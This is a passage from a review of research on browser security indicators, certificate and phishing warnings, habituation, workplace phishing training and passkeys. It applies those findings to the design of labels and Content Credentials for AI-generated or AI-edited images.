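The survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues suggested that the new icon would deter people. Only 53% of participants who saw it would have continued with their order, compared with 74% of those who saw the lock, and fewer chose it as the place to click for more information (40% against 50%). But according to the Chromium Blog, when Google replaced the lock with a neutral symbol for some Chrome users, they opened the site controls more often and expressed no confusion. That symbol may not have been the one in the survey, but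 the result gives reason to doubt that many shoppers would abandon a site because it had no lock.

On unencrypted pages, the "Not secure" notice replaced a neutral symbol that few people understood. Felt and colleagues showed mock-ups of a browser to about 300 people per version. When a black circle had "http" beside it, 40% said they would feel "not at all safe" on the site, compared with 58% for "Not secure". But a feeling reported in a survey may not change what people do, and the notice is still a passive indicator. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers interrupt users with active warnings when a site's identity looks suspicious. In 2021, Google added a similar warning for unencrypted sites, an optional mode in which Chrome shows a full-page warning before opening one.

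Google could stop marking encrypted pages as secure and warn only about unencrypted ones because encryption had become almost universal. By 2023, over 95% of the pages that people loaded in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, so warnings on the rest were rare enough to be informative. The browser can also always tell whether a connection is encrypted. Neither condition holds for pictures. Most genuine photographs have no credentials, so a notice on every unsigned picture would appear nearly everywhere. When a picture has no signal, a platform often has no reliable way to tell whether it came from a camera or an AI generator.

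The absence of a warning can also mislead people, since a phishing site with a certificate gets no "Not secure" notice. This may be less harmful than showing a lock on the same site. In the shop survey, only 6% of participants mentioned the absence of a warning when explaining their judgement, while 44% of those who saw a lock mentioned the lock. But the participants were used to a browser with locks, and people who have grown up without them may come to give more weight to the absence of a warning.

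### What the padlock did to websites

The padlock might also have protected people by giving website owners a reason to adopt encryption. An online shop owner who believed that customers looked for the padlock had a reason to buy a certificate, even if few customers did look. Once the site had one, every customer's card number was safe from eavesdroppers, whether or not the customer had ever noticed the padlock.

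The timing suggests that the padlock alone was too weak an incentive to get websites to adopt HTTPS. In 2013, after nearly two decades of padlocks, only 14% of the million most popular websites supported it. *It's been a really long time coming* (Helme, 2023) dates the real move to encryption to about 2014, shortly after Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance. When Felt and colleagues published in 2016, more than half of page loads used HTTPS.

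Warnings alone cannot explain that early growth either, because Chrome did not start marking pages "Not secure" until January 2017. Google had publicly discussed the idea for two years by then, so some site owners may have acted early. Certificates were also getting cheaper, and Malwarebytes lists both search ranking and the "Not secure" notice as pressures on publishers. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from any sign in the address bar.

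The designers certainly had website owners in mind. *Keeping Track of Changes in Chrome for HTTPS HTTP Indicators*, from DigiCert, another certificate company, describes Chrome's changes as both a response to the spread of encryption and a way to encourage it. A site that is switching to HTTPS often has small faults, such as one picture that still loads without encryption. Felt and colleagues advised browsers to show such a page as they would an ordinary HTTP page, because a worse symbol would discourage owners from switching.

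An icon for Content Credentials might likewise persuade news agencies and camera makers to sign their pictures, even if few readers click on it. But a signature protects people only if someone reads it or software acts on it, whereas the browser and website encrypt a connection automatically, even when the customer ignores the address bar.

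## Certificate warnings and the effect of seeing them often

A certificate warning is an active warning, a full page that a browser shows instead of a website when it can't confirm that it has reached the right site. In the 2007 bank experiment, 30 of the 57 customers who saw one entered their passwords anyway. Researchers have since measured how people respond to millions of these warnings in everyday browsing and tested how responses change when warnings are frequent.

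### What triggers a certificate warning

When a customer opens her bank's site, the bank's server sends a certificate. The browser checks that an authority it accepts signed the certificate, directly or through a chain of intermediaries, that the certificate is within its period of validity, and that it names the domain she asked for. These checks protect her against a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone who controls part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, answers in the bank's place. The attacker can get a valid certificate for his own domain but not for the bank's, so the check fails and the browser shows the warning.

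Such attacks do happen. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, mentions Facebook users in Syria who saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly intercepted their connections. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) But harmless faults can cause the same checks to fail, and the browser usually can't tell them from attacks. A website owner may forget to renew a certificate, or buy one for bank.com that does not cover www.bank.com. Felt's slides of the same title also list causes on the user's side, including antivirus software, Wi-Fi login pages and a wrong clock. A computer whose clock is set years in the past will reject a good certificate as not yet valid.

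Akhawe, Amann and colleagues (2013), in *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?*, measured how common these faults were by monitoring ten research, university and government networks with about 300,000 users for nine months. They checked the certificates from 3.9 billion connections with Firefox's code and found that 1.54% of the connections would have triggered a warning. In about 71% of these cases the browser could not trace the certificate to an authority it accepted, in 19% the certificate had the wrong name, and in 8% it had expired.

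The researchers assumed that none of these failures came from an attack, then calculated what would happen if attackers targeted one connection in a million. A million connections would produce 15,401 warnings, 15,400 of them false. Many of the connections fetched a picture or a script within a page, so users saw far fewer full-page warnings than 1.54% suggests, and nobody knows the true rate of attacks. But the conclusion that most warnings are false hardly depends on either figure, because attackers would have to target about one connection in 65 for even half of the warnings to be real.

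### What a user learns from heeding every warning

Suppose, more generously, that one warning in 1,000 marks a real attack. Most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one warning a month. A user who sees one a month will encounter a real attack about once in 83 years. After ten years and 120 warnings, there is an 89% chance that all of them were false (0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 0.89).

If she heeds 1,000 warnings, she gives up 999 safe pages. She may often discover this when the same site opens normally the next day. The other warning saves her from an attack, but because she left in time, she loses no money and sees nothing to distinguish that warning from the rest. She therefore experiences 1,000 inconveniences and no visible benefit. A neighbour who clicks past all 1,000 gets 999 pages that work, and the attacked page may appear to work too, since an eavesdropper who copies a password has no reason to break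 the site. Both have good reason to conclude that the warning is an obstacle.

Heeding every warning is worthwhile only if an attack does more harm than 999 lost visits. If a user values each lost visit at 50 cents, an attack has to cost her about $500. That may be true of a bank account but not of a recipe site, so a person who ignores warnings on unimportant sites may be acting sensibly. However, she may then ignore warnings on her bank's site too. Akhawe, Amann and colleagues describe this as a tragedy of the commons, in which people learn to ignore warnings from carelessly run websites and the customers of a careful bank are harmed as a result.

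### From laboratories to everyday browsing

Early laboratory studies suggested that few people took certificate warnings seriously. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2006 study in which 22 people were asked to tell genuine sites from fakes, and 15 of them quickly clicked past a warning without reading it. Only one could later say what the warning was about.

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues followed with *Crying Wolf* in 2009. They first surveyed 409 people online, and fewer than half said they would continue to a website after seeing a certificate warning. Then they brought 100 people into a laboratory, asked them to look up information on their bank's website and a university library's, and made warnings appear. Akhawe and Felt give the share who clicked past the warning in each of three browsers:

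| Browser | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 (small dialogue box) | 90% | 95% |
| Internet Explorer 7 (full page, one click to continue) | 90% | 100% |
| Firefox 3 (full page, several clicks to continue) | 55% | 60% |

People were far less cautious than the survey answers suggested, and barely more cautious with their bank's site than with a library's. The Firefox 3 warning, which was harder to get past, stopped many more of them, but partly because it was confusing: some participants asked to switch browsers because they could not work out how to continue. Sunshine and colleagues also designed their own warning. Fewer people ignored it, but so many still did that the researchers recommended finding ways to show fewer warnings.

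When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group, the harder page no longer stopped more people. 80% clicked past Firefox's warning and 72% past Internet Explorer's. Over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. A reader of these studies in 2011 could reasonably have concluded that people ignore certificate warnings whatever their design, or that laboratories are a poor place to test them.

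Akhawe and Felt settled much of this by recording how people responded to warnings on their own computers. Their data covered more than 25 million warnings shown in the spring and early summer of 2013 to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data. Firefox users clicked past 33.0% of certificate warnings, and Chrome users clicked past 70.2%. For warnings about malware and phishing sites, which are almost never wrong, the rates were between 7% and 23%. Users therefore heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warnings. The rates for malware and phishing warnings may be low because people respond to how often a warning is right, but those warnings also looked different and described a different danger.

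The gap between the two browsers is hard to interpret. Firefox stored a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Suppose a user leaves one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%), and Chrome would record nine in ten (90%), for identical behaviour. Chrome also didn't let anyone click past a warning on certain sensitive sites, such as PayPal, so its count excluded visits where people might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this exclusion could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. The Firefox figure also came from only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions of the browser.

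Warning design explained part of the remaining difference between Chrome and Firefox. In a later experiment, Google showed some Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning. People turned back at 44% of these warnings, compared with about 30% of Chrome's own. Google estimated that design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference between the browsers.

The same records suggest that at least some people considered what they were doing. Chrome's warning specified the problem, and users clicked past 82% of warnings about an unknown issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, about a fifth of the people who opened the final confirmation box unticked the option to accept the certificate permanently. Others hardly paused, since 47% of the Chrome users who clicked past a warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds.

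People also clicked fastest through warnings about the most common certificate error. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of fatigue, though they suggested that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked before. Chrome users pressed "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of warnings, and no one in the Firefox sample opened the technical explanation.

### Chrome's redesigned warning

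Google's team then tried to write a warning that people would understand, or at least obey. The old page was headed "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and explained that the computer's operating system did not trust the certificate's issuer. The new page was headed "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit card details. The new text scored between sixth- and seventh-grade level on a standard readability formula, down from eleventh grade.

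Felt and colleagues tested how well people understood warnings with one-question surveys, each showing a picture of a warning, and collected 7,537 responses. One survey asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: the computer might get malware, or a hacker might read the email. The second answer is correct, and 49% of people who saw the new text chose it, compared with 38% of those who saw Chrome's old text. The new text improved the score, but only to about the 50% expected from random guessing.

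Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18% picked bank statements, the right answer, while 65% chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Results for the old text were almost identical. People did judge an attack more likely to succeed while they were paying bills than while they were watching films, whichever browser's wording they saw.

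The team measured behaviour by showing four versions of the warning to random groups of people using early releases of Chrome in the summer of 2014. The new design had a bright blue button for leaving. To continue, people had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link.

| Text | Design | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% of 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% of 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% of 4,633 |
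| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% of 4,528 |

The new wording alone changed the share of warnings that people obeyed by 1.2 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The new design, with its more prominent exit, added another 26 points, nearly doubling the share. The clearer wording raised understanding by about 11 points on one question and not at all on another. The team did not test the new design with the old text, so the new wording may have had an effect that appeared only in the new layout.

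Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. Ordinary users heeded 37% of warnings before the change and 62% after it. The figure was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain the gain. However, most users saw at most one certificate warning a month and had little chance to get used to the new page.

Many more people obeyed the new design, but Felt and colleagues don't know how many people it protected from attacks, because they could not tell which warnings marked real ones. They also don't know how many people failed to find the link behind "Advanced" and thought they had no choice, or how many opened the page in another browser, although they saw no complaints from users who could not find the link. A browser maker can lose users to a competitor if it obstructs them too often, and Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) lists keeping users from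 switching browsers as one of the goals of Firefox's redesign, alongside comprehension and safe behaviour.

There is therefore strong evidence that interrupting people and giving them an easy exit changes their behaviour. It comes from real browsing and, for the easy exit, from a randomised experiment. The accuracy of warnings plausibly matters too, but this has been tested less directly, because nobody has randomly assigned some people to years of accurate warnings and others to years of false ones.

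### How habituation works

Habituation is a more basic process than concluding from experience that warnings are usually false. A person's response weakens because the same thing keeps appearing, as when someone who moves next to a railway stops noticing the trains. This can happen even if every warning is correct.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, explains the effect of repeated viewing with a theory from 1970. When a person first sees something, the brain forms a model of it. When the person sees it again, the brain unconsciously compares the new image with the model and responds less if the two match. A mismatch restores attention. The model also fades with time, so the response should partly recover after a break.

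Brain scans can detect this damping. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes repetition suppression, a fall in the brain's response to an image each time it reappears. Researchers have observed it in several brain areas, including those that handle vision. In an early scanning study of security warnings, Anderson, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues found a "dramatic drop" in the activity of visual areas when a warning appeared a second time. Schneier (2015) quotes the phrase on his security blog, in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

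*Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research, cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 over three showings. This drop doesn't by itself mean that people stopped heeding the message, since anyone who has read it once needs less time to recognise it again. Looking less matters only if people also make worse decisions, and a single session in a scanner can't show whether they do.

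### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran two longer experiments. In one, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 160 security warnings, which they rated for severity, and 100 ordinary software screens, all for three seconds each. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half, which the researchers call polymorphic warnings, appeared in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

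Participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered by about 0.4 of a point overnight, not enough to make up the loss. For the changing warnings, attention fell about a third more slowly within a session and about a fifth more slowly over the week. The brain scans showed differences in the same direction, but they were smaller and less certain. People don't normally see 160 security warnings a day, or view them in a scanner, so this experiment can show only that the mechanism exists.

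The second experiment tested decisions. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to visit what they believed was an independent app shop, and each weekday they installed and ranked three apps. Before each installation, a page listed the requested permissions. The researchers told students never to install an app if the list included permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Each student passed a quiz on this rule, and the researchers warned that students who reviewed too many such apps might lose course credit.

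The students saw an average of 4.7 permission pages a day. Just over a third of the pages contained one of the four forbidden requests. The table shows how often students turned those apps down.

| Permission page | Start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

In the statistical model, each additional page lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% when the appearance stayed the same and by about 1.2% when it changed. These small reductions added up, since a typical student had seen about 70 pages by the end of the experiment. A night's rest seemed to help, though the evidence was borderline.

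Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that there was no real danger. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had this experience, but only the group with the unchanging page lapsed so badly. This explains the 21-point difference between the groups at the end well, but not the 11 points lost by the group whose page varied. That loss could reflect continued habituation, a belief that the apps were harmless or boredom with the task. All the participants were students at one university, and 32 of the original 134 dropped out within the first seven days.

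Harmless and forbidden requests arrived on the same page, so the students had to read it every time to find out which it was. They had trouble with this, not with remembering the rule. People can easily miss a change in a familiar message. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people clicked through the same dialogue box many times in quick succession. When the researchers then changed its message, only 14% noticed at once.

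### Ordinary notices that dull the response to warnings

Software makers design their notices to look alike, so a security warning may resemble the dozens of routine messages a person dismisses each day. If habituation spreads between things that look alike, that person could already be used to a warning before ever seeing it.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 600 people recruited online (*The Fog of Warnings*). Participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and animations under time pressure. After each picture, a small notice reported their score, and they had to click "continue". At one point a security message appeared instead, apparently because of the website that had supplied the picture. Half the participants saw it after the first picture, before any notices, and the rest saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notices.

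The researchers used four security messages that varied in how much they looked like the score notice. A request for the user's location looked much like it, while a box about opening a spreadsheet looked quite different. They recorded how fast people moved the mouse and whether they accepted the request. People who had already dismissed 14 notices paid less attention to the security message and were less likely to make the safe choice. The effect depended on how closely the message resembled the notices.

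Fatigue could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers showed some participants a completely different image in place of the security message. From those participants' responses, they concluded that habituation was responsible rather than fatigue. Participants apparently took the messages seriously. One wrote afterwards of having paused "for a second and panic".

A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports the same overall result from two field experiments and a brain-scanning experiment. It adds that the effect may occur even in people who can consciously tell a warning from a routine notice, so teaching them the difference may not be enough. Giving the warning a distinct appearance, or requiring a different action to dismiss it, reduced the effect.

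### AI labels as a frequent and mostly harmless notice

A label on every AI-assisted image would recreate most of the conditions that weakened responses in these experiments. It would look the same each time and would usually mark a harmless edit, such as the removal of a lamp post from a holiday photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that a user scrolls past 20 labelled pictures a day and that one in 1,000 is meant to deceive her. She would see 7,300 labels a year, of which about seven would be on deceptive pictures.

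The label on the holiday photograph is accurate, because AI did alter the picture. But if the viewer treats labels as warnings of deception, they will be wrong 999 times in 1,000, and she will learn to ignore them much as browser users learned to ignore certificate warnings. If she treats them as neutral information, she may still stop noticing them, because habituation does not depend on whether a message is true. A platform could vary the wording, with "edited with AI" on some pictures and "made with AI" on others, but this would help only if she read a tag she had already seen thousands of times. Most participants in Bravo-Lillo's experiment missed a change of that kind at first.

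AI labels also resemble other small tags in a feed, such as "sponsored" or "suggested for you". If habituation spreads from those tags to AI labels, as it did from score notices to location requests, users may already be partly used to AI labels when a platform introduces them.

These predictions come from security warnings, and AI labels differ in ways that could matter. Participants in the experiments had to respond to each message with a click or a rating, whereas a label requires no response. Labels are therefore probably easier to overlook from the start, so people's response to them may have less room to decline with repetition. A familiar label could also work at a glance, just as a driver who no longer reads speed limit signs carefully still slows down for them.

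No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how people's responses to AI labels change as they see more of them. Such a study would have to follow the same people for weeks, as the app-shop experiment did, and check whether they still reacted when a label appeared on something deceptive.

Not all the remedies that worked for warnings would work for provenance labels. Changing a label's appearance would slow habituation, but it would also make a genuine label harder to recognise, especially if it came in 16 versions, as the students' permission page did. Showing labels less often has fewer drawbacks. A platform could mention routine retouching only in a post's details and keep a prominent, distinct notice for pictures that might mislead people about a real event. It would then need a way to identify those pictures, which an invisible watermark can't provide, because an AI-made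 birthday card and a fake picture of the Nepal flood can carry the same one.

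## Phishing warnings and phishing training

Most certificate warnings are caused by careless website owners who aren't trying to deceive anyone. In phishing, a fraudster uses a fake message or website to trick people out of passwords or money. The fraudster wants victims to miss every sign of danger and can keep changing the page until they do. Someone who passes off a generated picture as news also wants people to miss the warning signs.

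### What people looked at when they knew some sites were fake

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, showed 22 university students and staff 19 websites each and asked them to judge whether each site was genuine and explain why. This was an easy version of the task because participants had been told that any site might be fake. Seven sites were genuine, nine were copies of real phishing sites, and three were fakes that the researchers had built with more advanced tricks. On average, participants recognised 75% of the genuine sites but only 53% of the fakes, little better than guessing.

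Five of the 22 people judged websites only by what was on the page, including logos, layout and working links, and they got the five lowest scores. Another eight also read the web address. Only nine used any sign of encryption. Some of those who knew the padlock icon trusted a picture of it on the page, which anyone can put there, more than the padlock displayed by the browser.

The most successful fake was a copy of Bank of the West's site at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 people, including a customer of the bank who had expert security knowledge and checked every sign. Their average confidence was 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the two who recognized the site as fake. Some found an animated bear convincing, and one reasoned that it "would take a lot of effort to copy". Six clicked a logo that opened a genuine page where the certificate company Verisign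 vouched for the real bank. *Deceit and Deception*, a larger study of phishing cues, likewise reports that endorsement graphics made pages at deceptive addresses seem more authentic.

Participants also took a lack of polish as a sign of fraud. About three-quarters rejected a genuine page from the broker E*Trade, which had a plain design for mobile phones and an address belonging to another company. Polish was already poor evidence of honesty in 2006, because a fraudster could copy a whole site. It is even weaker evidence for pictures now that anyone can generate a detailed one in seconds.

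One man who scored 18 out of 19 had a better method. He opened a second window, typed in the address himself and compared the two pages, and sometimes he also searched for the organisation. He had done this ever since a relative fell for a phishing site. Few people would do this for every page they visit.

### Toolbars, pop-ups and full-page warnings

In 2006, Wu, Miller and Garfinkel tested whether browser toolbars that displayed security information about a site could help people spot fakes. According to Dhamija and colleagues, users still gave information to the fake sites 34% of the time. Many didn't notice the toolbar, and others saw it but trusted the site because it looked right.

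*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared this kind of passive indicator with the active warnings that browsers had just introduced. The researchers invited 60 people from around Pittsburgh to what they called an online shopping study. Participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and something cheap from eBay. After each purchase, the researchers sent a fake email from the same shop, saying that the order needed attention, and asked participants to check their inboxes. All but two clicked a link in at least one of the emails.

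| Warning on the fake site | Participants | Gave information to a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, pop-up | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, full page | 20 | 9 |
| Firefox, dialogue over a dimmed page | 20 | 0 |

The pop-up worked no better than no warning, partly because of its timing. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user had already started typing, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people in that group missed it at least once. It also offered no choice and recommended no action.

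Habituation helps explain the gap between the two active warnings. Internet Explorer used a similar page for certificate errors, and half the people who saw its phishing warning said they recognised it, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. But participants used the browser they already had, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The groups were also small, and a result of none in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in six. That rate would fit records of everyday browsing from 2013, when users clicked past 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings.

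The active warnings worked even on people who did not understand them. Two people closed the Internet Explorer warning without reading it, went back to the email and tried again four or five times, and concluded the website was broken. About a third of those who obeyed a warning believed their order would be cancelled, because they still thought the email came from Amazon or eBay. Of 25 people asked how the fake link had reached them, only three realised that someone unconnected with either shop had sent it.

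Passive warnings did better in a much larger trial, described in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021). The trial took place at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. A third of them saw the emails without a warning, a third saw a short banner above the text saying that the message looked suspicious, and a third saw a banner that also listed the reasons.

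Employees without a banner clicked on about 10% of the emails. Those with a short banner clicked on 3.6% and those with a detailed one on 3.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. The short banner was a sentence that readers could ignore, yet it prevented about two-thirds of the clicks. Unlike the pop-up, it was already above the text when they opened the message.

The banner was also always right, because the company put it on the simulated attacks but not on genuine emails that its filter marked as suspicious. Some employees may therefore have learned that a banner meant a test. In ordinary use, it would also appear above real invoices and newsletters, and people would probably trust it less.

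### Two large trials of workplace training

Employers have mostly tried to make their staff better at checking. The usual method is embedded training, in which a company sends its staff fake phishing emails and anyone who clicks sees a page that explains the mistake. The theory is that people learn best just after an error.

Lain and colleagues tested this in the same trial by sending only half of the employees to the training page. The page described the clues in the email the employee had just fallen for and offered a video and quizzes, all optional. The trained half clicked more often, on 6.1% of emails compared with 5.2%. They also took actions that would have let an attacker in, such as entering a password, more often (4.6% compared with 3.7%).

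In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the people who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. They may have thought the page meant that a security system had caught a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is tentative.

The other large trial, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent everyone a simulated phishing email each month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked got an ordinary error page. Each of the other four groups got a different kind of training after clicking. The training was either a page to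 read or an exercise with questions, and its content was either general or based on the email they had just clicked. The table shows how often people clicked on five of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
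| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. In the statistical model, training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 14%. Training helped, but an attacker who wrote about holidays instead of passwords could gain many times more clicks than it prevented.

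A small reduction in clicking also does little to protect an organisation that one stolen password can harm. If an attacker writes to 100 employees who each have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them clicks is above 99.9%, and it is still above 99.9% if training reduces each employee's chance to 8.3%. In the hospital trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months, and hundreds of them clicked for the first time on the eighth email.

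The hospital also required all full-time staff to take an annual online security course with videos and quizzes. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked.

### Why studies of training disagree

Embedded training reaches few people, and they spend little time on it. Only those who click on a simulated phishing email receive it, typically about one employee in ten for each email at the hospital. More than half of the training sessions there ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Laboratory studies have mostly favoured training, but their volunteers spend longer on the material. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, they spent 15 minutes on it.

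Some studies in real workplaces found encouraging results but had no untrained group for comparison. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June would have seen clicks fall by 94% even if its employees had learned nothing.

The best evidence for training comes from people who finish it. Hospital employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking on a phishing email than those who received one but didn't finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues reply that people who finished a page of reading showed no such advantage. But answering every question takes more commitment than scrolling to a button, so the people who finished the exercise may differ in carefulness from those who finished the reading.

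*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) also found that training helped, in a trial with 4,554 employees and three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. But a message warning of consequences worked at least as well as the training page, which few people read. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from being reminded that phishing exists. The trial was too short to show how long the effect of a reminder lasts.

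Other work suggests that the effect of training depends on how the lesson is presented. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules, or that urged people to report suspicious mail, largely removed this increase, while pages that marked up the clues in the email made it slightly larger. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can compare page designs but can't show whether training is better than no training.

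Hydari and colleagues also list a field trial with 355 people in which mindfulness training worked. But Rozema and Davis (2025) repeated a test of anti-phishing training on a large scale in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* and again found the training ineffective. In the randomised workplace trials, ordinary embedded training had almost no effect, though better designs may bring a modest gain.

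### Filters, blocklists and passkeys

According to the trade publication HR Dive, the hospital researchers recommended that employers focus on technical defences. The first of these is the mail filter, which removes a message before anyone has to judge it. Companies often set filters to let doubtful messages through, because losing genuine mail harms the business.

A few alert employees can supplement the email filter and protect colleagues who would have clicked. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. They estimated that if an attacker emailed 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, one of them probably within five minutes. About 68% of reports were accurate, and a second automatic filter sorted them, leaving IT staff roughly 1.5 emails a day to examine.

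A blocklist works at the next stage. A browser maker collects the addresses of known phishing sites, and the browser checks each address against the list before showing the page. If the address matches, the browser shows a full-page warning. The list can't include a site that nobody has found yet, so the first victims get no warning. *Phinding Phish* (Zhang, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) showed that anti-phishing tools' scores changed significantly with the freshness of the phishing addresses. The shopping experiment didn't test this problem, because the researchers had arranged for their fake sites to be on the lists.

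Filters and blocklists still leave some decisions to the user, but a passkey, which replaces the password, does not rely on her to judge whether a site is genuine. When a bank customer creates a passkey, her phone or computer generates a pair of keys for the bank's domain, keeps the private key and gives the bank the public key. At each login, the bank sends a new random number. The customer unlocks her device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The bank then checks the signature with the public key.

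When a customer logs in with a passkey, the browser gives her device the domain of the site she is on. If that site is the fake bankofthevvest.com, the device has no key for the domain and can't sign the login. Relaying a number from the real bank doesn't help the fraudster, because the browser still reports the fake domain. A password manager also won't fill in a password on the wrong site, but a determined customer can copy the password and paste it in. She can't do that with a passkey because she never sees the private key, so her login is just as safe if she doesn't notice the double v.

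Passkeys protect only the login. A fraudster can still ask a customer for her password if the bank accepts one as a backup, or persuade her to send him money.

### What a platform could block

A browser can block a fake bank site because the site either belongs to the bank or doesn't. There is no similar list of misleading AI images, because whether an image misleads depends on how it is presented. The generated pictures of the Nepal flood deceived people on Facebook, but in a fact-checker's article they inform readers. A platform could look for copies of images that fact-checkers have already exposed, but like a blocklist, this would come too late for the first viewers. It would also need to exempt articles that reprint a fake to expose it.

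Passkeys have no close equivalent for AI-generated content either. They work by withholding something the fraudster needs, whereas a misleading picture succeeds if people believe it. The shoppers who obeyed a warning were safe even if they still trusted the email, but a viewer who closes a warning and still believes the picture has not been protected. Automatic refusal could work where an organisation decides what to accept, as when an insurer takes only photographs signed by its own app.

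Small effects may matter more for fake pictures than for phishing. One click on a phishing link can let an attacker into a hospital's network, but the harm from a fake flood picture grows with the number of people who believe and share it. A cheap measure that reduced that number by a tenth would be worth having.

The email banner is the most hopeful precedent for AI labels because it prevented most clicks even though it was passive. But it warned readers that something looked wrong, which a "made with AI" label does not. Teaching people to look for labels could also make them less suspicious of content without one. Egelman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had read a help file about Internet Explorer's warnings became less suspicious of fake sites that showed none.

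## Content Credentials and checking tools tested with users

Content Credentials require viewers to open a record and interpret it themselves, whereas the banner above a suspicious email gave employees a conclusion they could read in a second. C2PA recommends four levels of display, ranging from minimal detail for casual viewers to the full record for investigators.

| Level | What the viewer sees |
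|---|---|
| 1 | A small icon or a few words, showing that the file has a credential and whether it passed its checks |
| 2 | A short summary after a click or tap: who signed the file, when, and how it began, for example in a camera or an AI generator |
| 3 | The full history, including edits and any earlier pictures that went into this one |
| 4 | All the technical data, usually in a separate tool for journalists, forensic experts or lawyers |

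C2PA recommends a pin-shaped icon, but an app may use another icon or plain text. It advises against adding a tick when a credential passes its checks, because the icon alone is meant to show this, though viewers can only know that if somebody tells them. In the summary, apps should write "Signed by" and a name, and separate what a device recorded from what a person typed in. For a picture captioned "Nepal", a location signed by the camera is evidence of where it was taken, while a typed location is only a claim.

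C2PA suggests different wording for different failures. If the signer is not on the app's accepted list, a notice might read "The identity of the signer can't be verified". If someone edited the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the notice might include the phrase "incomplete provenance". A credential without a trusted timestamp is valid only until the signer's certificate expires, so a genuine photograph can start to fail even if nobody has altered it. A picture that never had a credential shows no icon or notice.

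### Honest pictures with a broken record

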